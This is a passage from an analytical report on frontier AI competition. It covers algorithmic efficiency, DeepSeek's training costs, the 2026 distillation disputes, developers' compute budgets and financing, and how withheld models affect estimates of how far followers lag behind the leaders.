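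Gundlach and colleagues accept that long tasks prolong the leader's advantage, and they are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn things that no human text contains. Their evidence is also mixed, since the best models in a fixed price range had nearly caught up with the best overall, but models with a fixed number of parameters had not. Reinforcement learning now drives much of the progress at the frontier, so the argument is probably stronger for ordinary language skills than for the work on which leaders currently compete.

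Some efficiency gains may also be available only to developers with a lot of compute. In the experiments on individual innovations, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. The gain was less than a hundredfold at the smallest scales.

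Very roughly, their figures imply that the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would get half the benefit, which adds two or three months to its lag. A university with a millionth would miss most of the progress. So dependence on scale is a serious obstacle for small developers but a minor one for a company like DeepSeek.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted published results instead of running experiments, found the effect of scale negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the effect but suggests another cause, which is that developers were scaling up anyway and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If so, a developer short of chips might find improvements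 that a richer one never looks for.

Mertens and colleagues make the strongest case that followers without compute will fall behind. They compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. But their data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models were released, and the latest frontier model in them is GPT-4.5, which DeepSeek soon matched with less than a hundredth of the compute. The researchers also find that GPT-4.5 is inefficient for an OpenAI model, and that two models from one company can differ more than fortyfold in efficiency.

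### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its technical report gives the training time as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token therefore gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, about a third of its rated speed, which is normal for a well-run project.

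But the figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, and it uses a rental price for the chips instead of the cost of buying them and building a data center. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the reported figure. A newcomer with $5.6 million could not have made V3, because without the earlier research it would not have known how to set up the final run.

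R1, released the following month, started from V3. DeepSeek later put the extra training at $294,000, which again covers only the final stage.

The $5.6 million figure for V3 was close to the existing trend, although many people took it as proof that frontier training had suddenly become cheap. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and V3 came out 21 months later. By then, matching GPT-4 would cost about $2.5 million at the 7.8-fold rate, or about $10 million at the rate based on the 2.8-fold estimate. V3 did somewhat better than the trend, since it scored at least six points above GPT-4 on the ECI.

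Chinese developers' later disclosures are also partial. In June 2025, MiniMax reported spending $534,700 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model. That November, a press report put the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. Moonshot staff replied that the number wasn't official and that research and experiments made up much of the real cost.

*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that changes to Kimi K3's structure made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2, released a year earlier. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, also said that a new training procedure gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as older ones get out of 40 trillion, halving the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

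These details allow a rough guess at the cost of K3's final run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 specialized subnetworks for each token, so about 50 billion parameters are active. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at V3's prices. The true cost is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out post-training and the parts of the network that process every token.

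### Learning from the leader's outputs

The trends in chips and algorithms can't explain every cheap success. At sixfold a year, they account for only a twofold difference in compute over the five months between xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but these equally capable models differ a hundredfold. The rest could come from an inefficient run at xAI, an overestimate of its compute, unusually good engineering at DeepSeek, or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

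To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest token by token. The student gets worked solutions to problems that it might have needed thousands of attempts to solve by itself, and the leader has already paid for the search that found them.

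*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Before this training, the model scored under 1% on grade-school arithmetic problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3%, while training on reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models raised it to between 52% and 55%. Part of that larger gain probably came from learning how to lay out an answer. The reasoning helped much less on harder competition problems, where the model scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone.

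Distillation may work worst on the tasks that matter most at the frontier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a student model is trained only on situations its teacher encountered. When the student makes a mistake during a long task, it can end up in a situation its training examples don't cover, and it hasn't learned how to recover. If it has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a hundred steps. A developer can fix this by adding its own reinforcement learning, but that requires more compute and test environments, which reduces the savings from distillation.

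### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic described distillation as legitimate and widely used, but said the companies had violated its terms and regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

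If the reported answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the three developers together collected about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text in V3's pretraining. That is far too little for distillation to replace pretraining, but the answers could be very valuable in post-training, where good worked examples are scarce. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $480,000.

The dispute grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. On July 21, Huang denied that K3 was a copy of existing models and credited its gains to Moonshot's own designs. Chow (2026) then reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, had accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale.

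Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot had five weeks. That is too short to pretrain such a large model, but long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in post-training. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers saw no evidence for the accusation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

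Beijing soon made the same complaint about American companies, as Deccan Chronicle reported on July 27 in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). In September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a warning about "industrial-scale" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry also offered a different defense from Huang's, that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

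On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But in July, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, had conceded while criticizing K3 that distillation could not account for its performance. Moonshot may well have both distilled American models and built most of K3's capability itself. The public accusations describe how much data the Chinese companies took, but not how much that data improved their models.

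### Whether followers could continue alone

Leaders can make distillation harder by slowing down suspicious accounts and blocking networks that resell access. They could even keep their best models to themselves, but they would lose paying customers. In the economic model of *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), preventing distillation can also hurt users, because distillation can raise the quality of the models on the market.

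If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by *m*, then by the lag formula, losing access to distillation would add ln(*m*)/ln(27) years to its lag, or about four months if *m* is 3 and eight months if *m* is 10. The lag would increase once and then stay constant.

The outcome is worse if distillation is also the main way a follower learns new methods. If the follower's algorithmic gains slowed from sixfold to threefold a year while the leader's did not slow, its lag would grow by two and a half months every year. It would keep improving but would eventually drop out of any group defined by closeness to the leader.

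Followers would keep their weights, their staff and their published methods, and they could distill one another's open-weight models. But copying among followers only spreads abilities that one of them already has. To develop new ones, somebody would have to pay for the experiments that leaders now pay for, and budgets like the $5.6 million one don't include those experiments.

Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 at front-end coding, which suggests that Moonshot could do some of this work itself, since it is hard to beat a model by imitating it. K3's weaker results in mathematics and hacking suggest that Moonshot may not be able to do so in every field.

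Z.ai's progress is a partial test of what happens when a leader withholds a model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, so outsiders had little chance to collect its answers in bulk. Ruberry reported that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, rivaled Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai took only about four months to approach a capability it could not easily copy. But Z.ai may still have learned from other Claude models, and Anthropic has a reason to stress how close its rivals are because it wants tighter limits on distillation.

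## Counting who can pay for the largest projects

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A final training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $200 million. Many companies could pay for the training run but very few could match OpenAI's computing budget, so the number of firms that can afford frontier development depends on which costs are included.

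The final training run, including post-training, produces the model that users get. Developers also pay for experiments, which cover trial runs, artificial training data and models they never release. A developer's total annual computing bill also includes the cost of serving, which means running finished models for users.

### The cost of the final run

The standard estimate comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). They studied 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and found that the cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). People often quote a faster rate, a factor of 3.5 a year, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That rate is consistent with the same page's other figures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold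 a year since 2020, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so spending would have to grow by a factor of about 5/1.49, or 3.4, a year.

When Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of a training run, they count only the electricity it uses and the value its chips lose during the run. They assume that chips are worth 72% of their purchase price after a year, so three months of training uses up about 8% of the hardware's value. By this method, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, although the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. Renting the chips at public cloud prices costs about twice as much as the lost value and electricity, on average. A company that already has a data center, or can rent one, faces these smaller costs, but a newcomer that has to buy its own chips needs the $800 million before it starts.

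If the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it will reach $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organizations would then be able to pay for frontier models. The forecast is sensitive to the growth rate, with the low and high ends of their interval for the growth rate giving $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, and a factor of 3.5 a year giving $4.7 billion.

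To check the forecast, training compute has to be converted into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. They mostly assume a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 30% and $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million to rent, and the ends of the ranges give $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a model that relied heavily on it would cost more.

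Renting the compute to train Grok 4, an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have cost about $940 million, or roughly $470 million by the method that yields $40 million for GPT-4. The forecast for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, was about $300 million at the slower growth rate and $730 million at the faster one. So costs seem to have kept up with the trend until then.

At the same prices, by the method of Cottier and colleagues, a $1 billion run would need about 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. No developer has disclosed a run that large. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The final runs for those models therefore probably cost at most a few hundred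 million dollars each.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a larger run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, the $1 billion forecast will come true almost on time, but only for one company's largest model. Other models near the frontier will have cost much less.

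### Experiments cost more than the final run

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these figures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train, and with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The dollar figures in the last column below are calculated from the other two columns.

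| Developer and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

All three developers spent most of their research computing budget on work other than the final training runs for their released models. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs, but 35 times as much on research computing overall. A count based on spending on final runs therefore makes the smaller developers look more competitive than they are.

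These totals are four to ten times the cost of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but they counted only the work behind individual models, most of them older. The newer figures cover everything a company's researchers did in a year, including basic research and unsuccessful projects. They also measure money instead of operations, which makes the ratio higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

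In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected someone to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. OpenAI's final training runs for 2024 cost about half that in total, so the prediction was probably too high, at least for OpenAI. However, the company spent $5 billion on research computing.

If followers save money by copying what already works, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save on experiments.

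### Who had the most compute

Of the five American developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also became more efficient, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents.

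The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for all five in December 2025, covering research, training and serving. The last column shows the cost of renting that many chips for a year at $2 per H100e-hour.

| Developer | H100e | 90% range | Rental cost for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | $31 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | $28 billion |
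| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | $21 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | $17 billion |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | $11 billion |

The order is uncertain except at the bottom. Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta may have had more than Anthropic. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which posts and ads to show.

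The price of $2 is an assumption, but it is consistent with OpenAI's reported spending. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady percentage rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, which would have cost about $16 billion at that price. Press reports also put OpenAI's cloud bill for that year at $16 billion. Google and Meta probably pay less per chip because they own most of theirs.

OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which ranked fifth, but 35 times as much research compute as MiniMax. The top five were fairly close to one another and, as far as outsiders can tell, well ahead of most other developers.

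### Counts at $1, $10 and $30 billion a year

Spending has risen sharply since then. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute in 2025, just over 40% of what OpenAI spent. In 2026 it reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third. If fourth-quarter spending only matches the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about $29 billion.

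No comparable 2026 figures exist for Google, Meta or SpaceX, so their places in the table below are based on the December 2025 fleets and are less certain.

| Computing budget for 2026 | Developers that probably spend this much on their own models | Count |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX, and probably Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance | about 9 |
| $10 billion | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, and perhaps SpaceX | 4 or 5 |
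| $30 billion | OpenAI, probably Google, and perhaps Anthropic and Meta | 2 to 4 |

"Three to five" is therefore a reasonable answer for budgets between $10 billion and $30 billion. But about nine developers could pay for a $1 billion project, and OpenAI may be the only one that could pay for a $50 billion project.

Small differences decide whether several companies count. Anthropic will fall short of $30 billion if it spends $29 billion, but its third-quarter spending was equivalent to almost $40 billion a year. Google would pass if its computing were valued at rental prices and its fleet grew at all during 2026, but it might not pass based on what it actually pays for the chips it designs itself. Meta had 1 million H100e at the start of the year and would need an average of about 1.7 million to pass. SpaceX would pass $10 billion if it used all its own chips, but it now rents many of them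 out.

A fixed amount of money, like a fixed capability score, becomes easier to reach over time. In 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing, and OpenAI's year-end fleet would have cost under $2 billion a year to rent, so neither was near $10 billion. OpenAI passed that mark in 2025, and Google probably did too. Four or five developers had passed it by 2026, so the group has grown by this measure.

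The largest budget, OpenAI's, has also grown, from $16 billion in 2025 to a planned $50 billion. A developer that spent $10 billion in both years would fall from about 60% of OpenAI's budget to 20%. Anthropic is the clearest case of a company catching up. Its spending has risen from about 40% of OpenAI's in 2025 to roughly 80% at its latest rate, and is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

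### Companies that could spend more than they do

The table counts what developers spend on their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon could afford to spend more than that. Together with Google, Meta and Oracle, they held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's AI investment by the largest cloud and data-center companies at nearly $700 billion. Split evenly among five companies, that is about $140 billion each, so a $30 billion project would take roughly a fifth of one company's investment for the year.

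How much Microsoft and Amazon spend on their own models is unknown, but Epoch AI thinks both efforts may already have a lot of compute. Neither company has had a model near the top of the capability rankings. Both earn money by renting chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a large project of their own would compete with their best customers for those chips. If the group includes every company that could spend $30 billion, it has at least six members (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon), twice as many as a strict count of those that do.

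The share of chips a company owns is a poor guide to whether it builds frontier models. Oracle is among the five largest owners but doesn't build them, while OpenAI and Anthropic do and own very few chips.

### China's developers

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do combined. OpenAI had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue by February, and Anthropic had passed $47 billion by May. A tenth of their combined total is about $7 billion, or an average of $1.2 billion per Chinese firm. A firm with that revenue would barely exceed the lowest threshold in the table, even if it spent all of it on computing.

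The larger firms can pay more than their AI revenue suggests. Alibaba and ByteDance have big businesses in shopping, cloud computing and advertising, and better AI can raise income from those businesses even if customers don't pay for the AI directly. Start-ups have only money from investors and sales. At the end of 2025, Caixin Global (2025) reported that the internet giants mostly competed with each other, while prohibitive costs pushed most start-ups out of consumer apps and into products for particular industries.

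Access to chips is also a limit. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer may not be able to buy the chips it can afford. Epoch AI studied over 1,600 job postings from six Chinese developers and found that the developers still relied on Nvidia chips while exploring domestic ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, best known for food delivery, claimed to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors. If others can do the same at a reasonable cost, more Chinese firms will be able to buy the compute they can afford.

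A count of developers that can pay for a $10 billion project probably includes no Chinese companies, though Alibaba and ByteDance don't publish enough to rule them out. Yet the falling cost of reaching a given capability has kept Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek close to the leaders without matching their budgets.

Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They argue that other countries can run models and control how they are used, but that only a handful of states can train new ones at the leaders' pace.

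### Borrowing for chips

A company doesn't need to have the money already. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program to build computing infrastructure in the United States, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion and it was losing money. According to Epoch AI, even Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the program. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company created to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans, and the investors can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

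The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors who lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection get 8.5%. They will also be repaid last, which accounts for some of the difference, so Broadcom's promise lowered the rate by at most 2.75 points. The rest of the money, about $15 billion, pays for five data centers, with Google backing the rent.

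Repaying the chip debt in full through equal yearly payments at about 6% interest would cost Anthropic about $8 billion a year, nearly all the revenue it had when it announced the program. Anyone counting firms by their cash or revenue in late 2025 would have left it out. Its revenue then grew more than fivefold by May 2026, which made the payments much easier to afford.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, but this may be true only for the current leaders. Lenders accepted the risk because Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast and suppliers that profit from its growth promised to cover some of any losses. A start-up without a leading product would have trouble getting either the loans or the promises. Borrowing therefore helps firms already near the front stay there, and gives suppliers such as Google and Broadcom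 influence over who joins them.

### SpaceX rents a data center to a rival

In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its computing bill for 2025. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

Colossus 1 held about half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since expanded Colossus 2 to an estimated 1.5 million H100e, making it the largest known AI data center. SpaceX is also a major supplier to two competitors whose best models outscored its own in August.

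SpaceX may have made the deal because the chips earned more running Claude than running Grok. At $2 an hour each, 300,000 H100e would cost about $5 billion a year. Anthropic's rent also covers part of Colossus 2, so outsiders can't calculate the exact premium, but Epoch AI thinks it may be large. Anthropic could pay it because demand for its models exceeded what its own chips could serve.

A company can therefore compete at the frontier without owning its compute, and one that owns compute can lease it to others instead of using it to compete. Anthropic reached the frontier by renting compute, and SpaceX now rents out part of its fleet, though it is still competing. Once a lease ends, the owner can use the chips for its own models again, while the renter may have to find new ones.

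### Whether two firms could take most of the chips

The next table works through Epoch AI's illustration of how OpenAI and Anthropic could end up with most of the world's compute. The world total starts at 100 units and triples each year, while the two companies' compute quadruples.

| Year | The two firms | Everyone else | The two firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
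| 2 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

The two firms would need more than the world's entire supply of compute in year 6, so their growth has to slow by then, and it could slow much sooner. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 implies that its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If both firms grew at that rate and the world's total still tripled each year, they would have about a third of the world's compute after five years instead of 84%.

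Google and Meta are another obstacle. Together they owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have their own models and products to run. If they kept all of that compute for themselves, the other two firms could never have more than about two-thirds of the world's total. But Google already rents chips to Anthropic, so this limit could rise.

The cost of building so much may also stop the trend. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the two firms use most of the supply, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubles its investment every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

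Even in the full illustration, other developers' compute grows about 48-fold in five years. They would have a much smaller share, but far more compute than any developer has today.

The five American developers probably started 2026 with less than half of the compute in operation. The median estimates for them add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of Epoch AI's main estimate of 16 million for the total at the end of 2025. If chips take six months to go into service instead of three, the total was only about 12 million and their share was 51%. The remaining chips aren't all available to new developers, because companies use many of them for advertising, video and other products. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026, a sign that few were idle.

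### Whether leading takes the largest run

Anthropic's statement about its training compute weakens the case for a link between the biggest budget and the best model. At 30% utilization, the fleet it had in December 2025 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. A run of the size Nesov guesses for Fable 5 would take ten days. A final run of either size would use only a small part of the fleet's yearly capacity, and the $190 million cost of 10^26 FLOP is about 2% of what Anthropic spent in one quarter.

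*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also reports Anthropic's pretraining loss, or prediction error. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on the same index, at 137 compared with 149. In these cases, better post-training raised capability more than better pretraining did.

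凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of recent progress to better algorithms and said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its peers. Anthropic cannot see its rivals' data, so the comparison is a guess. McCandlish also said that compute remained an important basis for AI research. A project can be expensive even if its final training run is cheap, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments.

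Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

rate of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A developer with as much research labor as the leader, including work done by AI, but a tenth of its research compute would make progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its research compute, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share to less than half. If that is right, a rival with equally good AI researchers but fewer chips would not speed up as much.

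The exponents are assumptions, and the formula leaves out copying. Because followers can copy, a shortage of research compute should hold back a developer trying to take the lead much more than one trying to stay six months behind. The capability scores fit this. Several developers with modest budgets have come within ten points of the leader, but every developer that has held the top score was among the three with the most compute at the end of 2025.

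Among those three, the biggest spender doesn't always lead. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some other players. Anthropic took the top score in June 2026, in a quarter when it spent about half of OpenAI's quarterly average for the year. Google probably had more compute than Anthropic but scored below both companies. A developer can evidently lead with half of the largest budget, but none has recently led with a tenth of it.

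Serving users has become a different kind of barrier. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving in 2025, when it had around a billion users. Anthropic's computing bill roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, after its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. taekim thought that underestimating demand would probably cost Anthropic money, and the high rent for Colossus 1 is consistent with that view. Outsiders can't easily track the split between research and serving, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

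Serving a model is less of an obstacle for a company whose customers pay more than their answers cost. But a developer has to secure chips before the customers arrive, and if it misjudges demand, it either turns customers away or pays for idle machines. It can avoid much of this expense and risk by releasing its weights and letting other companies run the model. In mid-July 2026, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, including the top five. Developers that release their weights can reach many users without a large serving bill, but the hosting companies then collect much of the revenue that could have paid for the developers' next experiments.

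## Correcting the count for withheld models, company ties and market share

The counts so far include only released models. They also treat every developer as independent and give Microsoft, which has one small model above GPT-4's level, the same weight as Anthropic.

### What the leaders keep back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organizations that would use it for cyber defense, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organizations and mentions more than 40 others with access.

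On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. The delay was 63 days.

Lags measured from public releases leave out those two months. Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available closed ones, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. By this measure, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out, because it matched a level that Fable 5 had reached on June 9. Counting from Mythos Preview's restricted release instead makes the lag 238 days.

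Anthropic began using a first version of the model internally even earlier, on February 24, 105 days before Fable 5 came out. Counting from that date would make Ergo's lag 280 days, which is probably too long because the early version may have been weaker than the finished one. Mythos Preview may also have been slightly weaker than Fable 5, and if it scored lower than Ergo, even the two-month correction is too large.

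The two-month correction does not apply to every follower. Counting a withheld model lengthens a follower's lag only if no public model had already reached the follower's level. When several developers are close to the lead, a public model is more likely to have done so. On the ECI, the first record-holder to score above Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on March 5, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3's lag on that index therefore needs no correction for the restricted release, and at most nine days for the internal use that began in February. On Raschka's index, a public model first reached K3's level on April 23, so the restricted release adds 16 days.

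Withholding a model also affects counts based on distance from the leader. On April 20, eight developers were within ten points of the best public model. Three days later, the release of GPT-5.5 Pro cut that group to five. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, it was slightly better than GPT-5.5 Pro, and including it would have cut the group to about five even before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. The number of developers past GPT-4's score would not change, because Anthropic had passed that score long before.

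Developers can also withhold only some of a model's abilities. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). General scores then need little correction, but public tests of hacking skill may miss most of the leader's advantage.

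### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. So at least two developers had models that could do important research but that outsiders could not yet test.

The announcement doesn't provide enough information to calculate a number of days. The companies are keeping the exact dates secret, and a model that was unreleased during the tests may have come out since, perhaps as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

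A discovery also depends on who is using the model and what they are allowed to ask. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos Preview. By then Fable 5, which was about as capable, had been public for seven weeks, but its safeguards send cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the public would have had trouble repeating the work.

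### Followers have unreleased models too

Anthropic and OpenAI warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Followers also test models before releasing them, and a fair comparison has to allow for this:

corrected lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay,

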